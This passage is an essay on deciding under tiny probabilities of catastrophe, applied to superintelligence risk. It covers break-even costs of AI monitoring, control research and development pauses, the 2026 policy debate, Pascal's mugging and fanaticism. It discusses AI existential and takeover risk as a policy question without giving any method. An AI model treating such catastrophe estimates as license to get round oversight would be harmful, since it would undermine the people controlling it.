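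The legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects strict precautionary principles because precautions carry their own risks, so a rule against taking any risk would forbid every choice, including doing nothing. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) he defends a narrower principle for catastrophes, under which regulators should give special attention to the worst outcomes, even when these are unlikely or nobody can estimate their probability well. He argues that regulators should be willing to pay extra for a margin of safety, as a family does for insurance, while still considering the cost.

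Sunstein's principle lowers the break-even probability. If a government would pay up to five times the expected benefit of a precaution, the break-even probability falls from 1 in 800 to 1 in 4,000. The principle doesn't specify how large this margin should be, which leaves room for both judgement and exaggeration. For cheap precautions, the choice between Sunstein's principle and expected value hardly matters, because almost any estimate from the debate exceeds the break-even probability. The choice does matter for expensive restrictions, where Sunstein's principle is more sensible than maximin because it still includes costs and lost benefits.

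### Monitoring, research, contingency plans and restrictions

"Taking superintelligence seriously" can mean anything from testing new models to stopping AI development. The table gives rough break-even probabilities for five responses, valuing 8 billion lives at $10 million each. The costs and effects are invented. Because *r* is so uncertain, the last column shows the break-even probability if each response removes only a hundredth as much of the risk.

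| Response | Cost | Share of risk removed | Break-even | If it removes 100 times less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, such as testing models for dangerous abilities | $100 million | 0.1% | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 8,000 |
| Research on controlling more capable systems | $5 billion | 1% | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 1,600 |
| Contingency plans for slowing development | $10 billion | 1% | 1 in 80,000 | 1 in 800 |
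| A short compulsory delay | $1 trillion | 1% | 1 in 800 | 1 in 8 |
| A halt lasting years | $50 trillion | 20% | 1 in 320 | 1 in 3 |

At the median sceptic's 0.12%, monitoring and research pass in both columns, contingency plans pass in the first and narrowly fail in the second, and the restrictions fail in both. At the concerned group's 20%, everything passes except a long halt that is a hundred times less effective. Someone who pools the two groups' estimates to get 2% should support restrictions if the restrictions are likely to work about as well as the first column assumes. The two groups' disagreement about probability therefore matters mostly for the last two rows.

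The proposals of late 2026 combine several of these responses. VandeHei and Allen report that on 30 November Amodei asked Congress to require risk assessments, independent audits and outside evaluators working inside AI companies, which are all forms of monitoring. Government power to block a model's training or release is closer to a contingency plan, because officials would use it only if something looked wrong. A 60-to-90-day wait before a company can use a new model to develop the next one is a restriction, because it applies even when every test goes well. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

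Amodei's position has become stricter as his estimate of the danger has risen. Anthropic supported transparency laws in 2025, but in a later essay Amodei wrote that "now the risks are clearly here" and compared powerful models to aircraft, which need technical tests before they fly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because people's choices can change the risk. In the formula's terms, he thinks *r* could be large. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

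Some critics think the plan is much too weak. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations for an international slowdown. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and the world would lose its benefits.

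Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on improving later models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. If the dangerous level is six model generations away, as he supposes, the waits would add only 12 weeks in total. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the sensible thing is to stop the car.

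Amodei, Lifland and Häggström all think the danger is serious, but they disagree, mainly about how much a short delay would reduce it. Two weeks is enough to run some tests but probably not to fix a serious problem, so the promised delay is useful only if Anthropic would keep waiting after a bad result. Sacks instead objects to the cost. Evidence about how long safety tests take and what they cost small companies would help with both disputes, while a better estimate of p(doom) would settle neither.

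The asteroid agencies had agreed on the 1% and 10% thresholds years before anyone discovered 2024 YR4, so nobody had to negotiate them while the probability was rising. Governments and AI companies could similarly decide in advance which test results would stop a model's release. They would also have to avoid loosening those limits later. Feynman found that NASA had originally allowed a shuttle engine to run for only half as long as two test engines had run without failing. After turbine blades cracked at the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA made that the new limit. The people who relaxed the rule were also responsible for launching on time, which is a good argument for outside evaluators. Ball quotes Amodei admitting that, in Anthropic's own safety reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

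## Tiny probabilities and the limits of expected value

Under the break-even rule, a billion-dollar precaution is worth buying against any disaster, however unlikely, if the loss would be large enough. Few people object to this when the probability is 1 in 800,000 and 8 billion lives are at stake. The rule is much harder to accept when the probability is 1 in 10 quadrillion and the only evidence for the stakes is a stranger's word.

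### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger asks for five dollars and says that if he doesn't get it, he will use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for enormous numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

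Yudkowsky accepts that bigger threats are less believable, but thinks a threat's size grows much faster than its probability shrinks. A common formal version of Occam's razor gives a hypothesis less probability the longer its shortest description is, but 3↑↑↑↑3 takes only a few symbols to describe. He asked what would happen if someone tried the trick on an AI built to multiply probabilities by values, since it would have no instinct to dismiss the threat as absurd. He had no solution, but said he would sooner question his own grasp of rationality than pay.

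Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retells the story with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for a wallet containing 10 livres, worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal gives a credence of 1 in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶) that the man has magic powers and would use them to keep any promise he made. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days. The expected value of paying, in happy days, is

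$$10^{-16} \times 10^{18} - 1 = 99$$

Pascal can't find a flaw in the mathematics, so he hands over the wallet.

He reasons better earlier in the story, when he gives the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning with 100 livres but a much lower chance of returning with 20,000. If his credence always fell at least as fast as the promise grew, no promise could be large enough to win him over. His mistake may have been to name a credence for *any* promise before he heard this one. But he would still need a reason for his credence to fall that fast however large the promise became, and Yudkowsky couldn't find one.

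Another reply is that some unseen being might reward Pascal just as generously for refusing, so the two possibilities cancel. But this works only if their probabilities are almost exactly equal. With 10¹⁸ days at stake, paying is worthwhile if it raises the probability of the reward by just over 1 in 10¹⁸ compared with refusing, and people keep their promises slightly more often than they do the opposite.

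### Fifty thousand good trades

Philosophers call Pascal's principle fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines it roughly as the view that for any probability *ε* above zero, however small, and any gain *v*, however large, there is some finite prize *V* such that an *ε* chance of *V* is better than *v* for certain. Expected value leads to fanaticism whenever value has no upper limit, because an *ε* chance of any *V* greater than *v*/*ε* has a higher expected value than *v*.

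Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, describes a case in which following expected value would almost certainly never bring good results, despite the common defence that it does so on average if you follow it often enough. Every fifty years Satan offers to flip a coin that is extremely unlikely to land heads. Heads would bring bliss on an unimaginable number of planets, and tails would bring fifty years of torture for everyone on Earth. The prize is large enough for the expected value to favour accepting every time, but 20 million flips would almost certainly all land tails, and people would suffer for a billion years and gain nothing.

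Replacing expected value with another rule isn't enough to avoid the problems with tiny probabilities, as Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. In their example, you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for 10 years that works with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², then 1,000 years with probability 0.999³, and so on.

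| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | $10^{100}$ | 90% |
| 1,000 | $10^{1{,}000}$ | 37% |
| 10,000 | $10^{10{,}000}$ | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | $10^{50{,}000}$ | about 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |

Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and the chance of winning it by 0.999, which seems an excellent bargain, but after 50,000 trades you will almost certainly die that night without the prize.

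There are only three ways to respond. You can be "timid" and say that at some point no increase in the prize makes up for a slightly lower chance of getting it. You can be "reckless", Beckstead and Thomas's word for what Wilkinson calls fanatical, and agree that the last ticket is better than the first. Or you can deny that if B is better than A, and C is better than B, then C must be better than A. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set the third response aside and examine the first two, both of which they find troubling.

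### The defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson accepts the last ticket, at least where the prize is a better world rather than a longer life for one person. He imagines that you have $2,000 to give away. You could prevent one death from malaria with certainty, or fund research on computers made of positronium, a form of matter that may be everywhere in the far future. The research has perhaps a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson's own intuition is to save the life, but he thinks intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict when the chance of a false fingerprint match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

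This evidence is a good reason to distrust the feeling that fanaticism is absurd, but it isn't a reason to think fanaticism is true. For that, Wilkinson relies on problems with the alternatives. Suppose you would give up saving one life for certain to get a one in a billion chance of some enormous prize, but no prize at those odds would make you give up saving a thousand lives for certain. Multiplying all the stakes in the first choice by a thousand would then reverse your preference, though the choice has the same structure. You could avoid this by refusing such odds even when the certain gain is trivial. But then there must be two probabilities, as close together as you like, such that no prize at the lower one is better than even a trivial prize at the higher one.

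Wilkinson's other argument is that if the best outcome is the one with the most total value in all of history, you don't know how good any outcome would be overall, because you don't know how well life went in ancient Egypt. The totals for a safe option and a long shot both include this same unknown amount. If your uncertainty about it is wide enough and has the right shape, the long shot is at least as likely as the safe option to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some. Almost any theory of rational choice then favours the long shot. So someone who would reject the long shot on its own has to accept it because of ignorance about events that neither option can change.

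To make this worse, Wilkinson supposes that the uncertainty is about the ancient Indus Valley, and that years of research could remove it. Whatever the research found, this person would go back to preferring the safe option. They must therefore choose the long shot today while knowing that they would reject it after doing the research.

But fanatics face equally strange results. Beckstead and Thomas use the St Petersburg gamble, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 units of value if this happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value:

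$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\times 4 + \tfrac{1}{8}\times 8 + \dots = 1 + 1 + 1 + \dots$$

The game's expected value is infinite, but the actual prize is always finite. A fanatic who wins any prize should therefore want to trade it for another turn. Beckstead and Thomas show that, under very weak assumptions, fanaticism leads to gambles of this kind even without expected value.

They also show that fanatics must prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite good. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that fanatics would then have to spend their time looking for tiny differences in the probability of infinite value, since nobody can be certain that infinite value is impossible. Preventing extinction would matter to them only if it improved the chances of infinite value.

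So Wilkinson has shown that refusing the long shot has serious drawbacks, but not that accepting it is better. Being unsure which side is right doesn't let you compromise between them. Suppose you are 99% sure that fanaticism is wrong and you treat the remaining 1% like any other uncertainty, multiplying it by what would be at stake if it were right. The stakes have no limit on that view, so Beckstead and Thomas conclude that you will end up choosing as a fanatic would.

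### Putting a ceiling on value

The mugging fails if value has an upper limit. If no number of happy days is worth more than a million times one happy day, the mugger's best offer is worth at most 10⁻¹⁶ × 10⁶, or a ten-billionth of a happy day, and Pascal should keep his wallet. Kosonen argues that the standard axioms of expected utility theory already imply such a limit, so it isn't an arbitrary addition.

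A ceiling on value is more plausible for the length of one person's life than for the number of people helped. Saving a thousand strangers seems a thousand times as good as saving one, however many people are already safe. If the ceiling applies to all the value in the universe, how much it matters to help someone depends on how much good exists elsewhere. Beckstead and Thomas point out that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people would then hardly matter if enough wonderful things had happened long ago in distant galaxies.

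They also describe a case in which a ceiling on value, intended to stop people betting on far-fetched possibilities, can lead them to do so. Historians in a near-perfect society can't rule out a conspiracy theory that the past was terrible. If the official history is true, the world is already close to the ceiling, and extra benefits add almost nothing. The citizens might therefore do better to choose an action that helps a few people only if the conspiracy theory is true over one that helps everyone if it is false, even though it is almost certainly false.

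Yudkowsky's mugger makes a threat instead of a promise, so justifying a refusal also requires a floor on how bad an outcome can be. With a floor, once enough people are suffering, the suffering of another billion makes the outcome barely worse. Beckstead and Thomas find this even less plausible than a ceiling on how good an outcome can be.

### Ignoring small probabilities

A simpler rule is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton defends it today, arguing that people live only once. *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors, illustrates the idea with a choice between a certain 990 units and a gamble. The gamble has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning a million units and otherwise loses 10, so its expected value is higher by a hundredth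 of a unit. Anyone who could take the gamble a million times should do so, but a person with only one chance will almost certainly lose 10 units.

Wilkinson replies that this suits decisions about your own life better than moral ones. How well the world goes depends on many decisions by different people, so even rare successes can add up across them. But they add up only if people take enough independent gambles, and at Satan's odds there would never be enough.

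The main difficulty with ignoring probabilities below a threshold is that any probability can be divided into smaller ones. A 50% chance of ten happy years is made up of many slightly different ways those years could go, each with a very small probability. A rule that ignores each of them ignores the whole 50%. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ranking all the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extreme ends. But under the repaired rule, a chance just below the threshold of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one life.

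Ignoring tiny probabilities causes a more practical problem when an action is divided into many small ones. Rethink Priorities cites the philosopher Richard Chappell's example of an asteroid that is going to destroy all life. A billion people can each fire a missile with a 1 in a billion chance of deflecting it. If they all fire and the missiles succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is about 63%. But if everyone ignores chances below 1 in 100 million, nobody fires.

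Discounters could try to judge the whole set of choices together, but they still have to make each choice when it comes. Kosonen finds that they are vulnerable to "money pumps", series of choices that are certain to leave a person worse off. According to Cibinel (2023), any precise version of the rule either gives verdicts much like the fanatic's or produces circular preferences, and letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't help.

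Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, would let people ignore outlandish possibilities, but not merely improbable ones. An outcome is outlandish, in Kaczmarek's sense, if it could happen only under theories of the world that you hardly believe at all. Suppose a warlord promises, in return for your pocket change, to release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. Snow is extremely unlikely, but most people would pay, because snow in Los Angeles fits their understanding of the world, unlike interdimensional magic.

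This matches most people's reactions better than a threshold does. It still depends on reasonable beliefs about how the world works, and those beliefs have sometimes been badly wrong. Superintelligence doesn't seem outlandish in Kaczmarek's sense, even if it sounds strange, because it breaks no known physical law and many researchers who understand AI well expect it.

### Stochastic dominance

Stochastic dominance, the principle behind Wilkinson's Egyptian argument, can also be used against the mugger. It rules out an option if another has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. Tarsney (2019) proposes in *Exceeding Expectations* that rationality may require only this, leaving people otherwise free to choose as they like.

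This would seem far too permissive if the options were compared in isolation. A 50% chance of saving a thousand people doesn't dominate saving one person for certain, because the gamble is more likely to save nobody. But Tarsney points out that anyone who cares about the total value in the universe is extremely unsure how much of it there is. Adding this background uncertainty to both options can make the gamble dominant, and choosing it is then compulsory.

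Wilkinson cites a result that shows how much uncertainty this takes. If the uncertainty follows a Cauchy distribution, a long shot with a large enough prize becomes dominant once the spread is at least *v*/*ε*, the certain gain divided by the long shot's probability. When the alternative is saving one life, a 1 in a million long shot becomes compulsory only if you are unsure about the total on a scale of about a million lives. For a 1 in 10³⁰ long shot, the scale is 10³⁰ lives. Tarsney's rule can therefore require ordinary gambles while leaving people free to refuse the mugger.

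Under this rule, where the line falls depends on how unsure you are about distant galaxies, which seems irrelevant to most choices. The rule also still allows people to pay the mugger if they want to. The line may be lower than many people would like, too. Wilkinson reports that Tarsney thinks reasonable people are unsure enough about the universe to make many gambles compulsory at odds of 1 in a billion, and probably at much longer odds. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney, 2023) argues that nobody can reject fanaticism in every case without giving up one of three very plausible principles. One of them is that any outcome, however good or bad, could be made better or worse.

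### Estimates that deserve little trust

Rethink Priorities distinguishes a small chance you know from a small credence you have more or less made up. A roulette player at a well-run casino knows that the chance of a 12 is 1 in 38. Pascal has no comparable model of muggers. He can't tell from his evidence whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻³⁰, so Rethink Priorities thinks he may treat both as zero. The threshold for ignoring a probability is then no longer arbitrary, because it lies wherever the evidence becomes too coarse to guide a choice. The missile crews in the asteroid example still have to act, since they know their odds.

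But a probability that Pascal can't measure may still be greater than zero. If he thinks 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻³⁰ are equally likely to be the right figure, his overall credence is their average, about half of 10⁻¹⁵. That can still be high enough for expected value to favor accepting the offer, so to turn it down he needs a further reason to expect its true value to be low.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave one in a 2011 essay. Before you see any estimate, you have some idea of how much good projects of a certain type usually do. An estimate is a measurement with an error, so you should combine it with that prior expectation and give more weight to whichever is more precise. If both follow normal distributions (bell curves) and the prior is centred on zero, the adjusted value is

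$$\text{adjusted value} = \text{estimate} \times \frac{\text{prior SD}^2}{\text{prior SD}^2 + \text{error SD}^2}$$

where SD is the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Suppose the prior has a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates a project's value at 1,000 with an error of 10. The adjusted value is 1,000/101, or about 10. The next table shows what happens to the same estimate as the error grows.

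| Standard deviation of the error | Estimate of 1,000 becomes |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 990 |
| 1 | 500 |
| 10 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 |

The adjustment works well against the mugger. He claims to offer a surplus of 99 happy days, but his word is such poor evidence that the error must be at least as large as the claim. With an error of 99 days, the adjusted surplus is about a hundredth of a day. If the error always grows in proportion to the claim, a bigger promise is worth less after the adjustment, so the mugger can't make his offer more attractive by raising it.

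However, this adjustment depends heavily on the assumption that true values follow a normal curve. With a standard deviation of 1, the curve gives a chance of only about 1 in 10²³ that a given project has a true value above 10. If eradicating smallpox had been worth ten standard deviations, a donor with that prior would have dismissed it unless the evidence was overwhelming. Under a prior that allows for rare, enormous successes, estimates shrink much less. The adjustment is a good reason to distrust large estimates with little evidence behind them, but its exact size depends on a prior that people also have to guess.

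### Is superintelligence a mugging?

Concern about superintelligence resembles Pascal's mugging in that both involve enormous stakes and disputed probabilities, but the probabilities are very different in size. In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Lewis argues that people who worry about a catastrophic risk they put at 1 in 1,000 aren't thereby falling for Pascal's wager. He suggests that Pascal's mugging isn't a concern for probabilities above about one in a million, because people sensibly guard against such risks all the time.

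A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flying, and Lewis estimates that an engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one in a million flights. Airlines still train pilots to fly on the remaining engine, and pilots plan for a failure before every take-off. Few people would call this irrational, even though a single preparation by one pilot reduces the risk of a fatal crash by even less than one in a million.

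Lewis's other main example is voting. The chance of casting the decisive vote in a fairly close election is roughly 5 divided by the number of voters, or 1 in 20 million with 100 million voters. If the better government would be worth $100 to each of them, the expected benefit of one vote is

$$\frac{1}{20{,}000{,}000} \times 100{,}000{,}000 \times \$100 = \$500$$

With a million voters the chance rises to 1 in 200,000, but fewer people benefit and the answer is still $500. In a comment on Lewis's essay, Chappell argues that the size of the electorate therefore shouldn't matter, however small the chance becomes. He thinks a tiny probability is worth acting on if it is well grounded. If good astronomical data showed that a new telescope had a 1 in a trillion chance of preventing extinction, he thinks people should take that calculation at face value. They should distrust probabilities that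 somebody more or less invented and that could be wrong by many powers of ten.

The median sceptic in the 2023 adversarial collaboration gave a 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century, 1,200 times Lewis's threshold. By his test, the danger is clearly not a mugging. That is less clear by Chappell's test, since nobody has a record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a probability. Lewis agrees that this matters, but he would lower the estimate to account for it, perhaps by several powers of ten if the whole idea seems outlandish, and then treat the result like any other probability. Dividing by a thousand would reduce the sceptic's figure to about 1 in a million and the concerned group's to 1 in 5,000.

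### The chance of making the difference

Lewis's comparison with p(doom) leaves out the probability that acting would change the outcome, as a story from a 2026 debate about AI safety shows. In the story, everyone knows that God will flip a coin at the end of time, sending all people to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make it land heads in return for your wallet. When you protest that this is a Pascal's mugging, he replies that it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50%.

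His reply fails because, although the coin may well land tails, there is almost no chance that paying him would change the result. Likewise, a p(doom) of 20% doesn't show that a donation to AI safety is a sensible bet. The donor needs to know how likely the donation is to avert a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened.

That chance can be very small for one person. Suppose 10,000 people contribute equally to a programme that removes 1% of the risk. The next table includes only the 8 billion people now alive.

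| Chance of catastrophe | Chance that the programme averts it | One worker's share | Expected lives saved per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 1 in 83,000 | 1 in 830 million | 10 |
| 2% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 million | 160 |
| 20% | 1 in 500 | 1 in 5 million | 1,600 |

Every figure for the whole programme is above Lewis's threshold, and every figure for one worker is below it. It would be odd to conclude that the programme is prudent but that everyone working in it is acting on a probability too small to matter. The same reasoning would stop people from voting and missiles from being launched. Lewis makes this point about crossing the road. He estimates that crossing once without looking carries about an 8 in a million chance of serious injury, which a person might ignore, but someone who did it every day for 70 years would have about an 18% chance of being seriously hurt. He suggests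 asking whether the probability exceeds one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing or grouping the actions. For public policy, the natural unit is the whole programme, because that is what a government decides on.

This argument doesn't justify paying the mugger. A billion missiles with independent chances add up to a good chance of success, but payments to a billion muggers would all fail if interdimensional magic doesn't exist. AI safety lies somewhere in between, because all 10,000 workers could fail together if controlling a superintelligence turned out to be impossible. The collective argument is therefore only as strong as the evidence that the programme would remove 1% of the risk, and that evidence is much weaker than an airline's evidence about engines. If the programme removed 0.01% of the risk instead, the whole programme would have about a 1 in 8 million chance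 of averting the catastrophe, using the sceptic's 0.12% estimate.

Someone working on AI safety may also *raise* the risk. Many people in the field believe that some of its respected projects make catastrophe more likely, though they disagree about which ones. Another comment on Lewis's essay describes an imaginary country that will explode unless all its adults stamp the correct foot. Nobody knows which foot that is, and stamping the wrong one would destroy the country at once. A campaign for left-foot stamping is worthless, but asking the country's prophet, who has a perfect record, which foot to use would be well worth the trouble. Similarly, research on which AI safety measures work is useful to people who don't yet trust any of them.

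### 10⁵² future lives

Some arguments for preventing extinction do depend on tiny probabilities. Tarsney quotes a 2013 article by Bostrom, who estimates that a civilisation descended from ours could support the equivalent of at least 10⁵² human lives. Bostrom gives this estimate only a 1% chance of being right and considers an action that lowers the risk of existential catastrophe by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. The expected number of lives is

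$$10^{52} \times 0.01 \times 10^{-20} = 10^{30}$$

On this reasoning, an action with almost no chance of success is worth more than saving everyone now alive. Bostrom puts the benefit at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰, but his own figures imply a benefit ten billion times larger.

This has the same structure as the mugging Bostrom had described about four years earlier. No evidence could distinguish a reduction in risk of 10⁻²⁰ from an *increase* of 10⁻²⁰, and nearly all the value comes from a number of future people that nobody can check. Karnofsky's adjustment would shrink the estimate to almost nothing. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021) shows how easily such reasoning leads to absurd conclusions. A stranger in a pub asks Pascal's descendant for a pint of beer, relying not on magic but on the tiny chance that an everyday action could change humanity's long-term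 future. With 10⁵² lives at stake, almost any action becomes enormously important, and nobody can say whether its effects would be good or bad.

David Thorstad makes a different objection, that a high risk of extinction makes the future *less* valuable in expectation. Suppose the risk is *r* in every century. People who survive this century can then expect the benefit of 1/*r* centuries on average, counting this one. Removing a share *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of surviving it by *fr*, so the gain, measured in centuries, is

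$$fr \times \frac{1}{r} = f$$

Removing 1% of this century's risk is therefore worth 1% of one century of human life, whether the risk is 20% or 0.12%. That is a great deal, but not astronomical. Even at a steady risk of one in a million per century, humanity would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a billion years. Thorstad also doubts that future populations would grow to the size that available resources allow, since people may choose to have fewer children.

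Bostrom's argument therefore needs an extra premise, that the danger will soon fall to almost nothing and stay there. Its defenders can reply that a superintelligence people controlled successfully might remove most other dangers, and that settlements on many planets would be hard to destroy all at once. These are only possibilities, and Thorstad is right that people who warn of very high risk this century need to explain why later centuries would be so much safer. But even a one in a trillion chance that the premise is true leaves 10⁴⁰ expected future lives, so a fanatic, who is willing to multiply by such numbers, will reach much the same conclusion. Thorstad's objection is most persuasive to people who already think that tiny probabilities shouldn't settle the matter.

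Someone can reject Bostrom's calculation and still care about future people. According to a summary of her work on the far future, Kosonen argues that even people who discount small probabilities can still hold that the far future matters most. If a whole programme has a 1 in 5,000 chance of averting extinction, for example, few people would treat that chance as zero, and the rest can then ask how much a longer human future is worth.

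Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone, says that people worried about extinction should not argue from small probabilities of large effects. He thinks some precautions have at least a moderate chance of working and should take priority. He also thinks it is bad reasoning to argue that a conclusion holds however low the probability is, because then no evidence could change it. Someone who gave dangerous superintelligence a 1 in a trillion chance, and still wanted to spend heavily on preventing it for the sake of 10²⁰ future people, would be making that mistake. The median sceptic's estimate of 0.12% is about a billion times higher, and it implies nearly 10 million expected deaths even if we count only people alive now.
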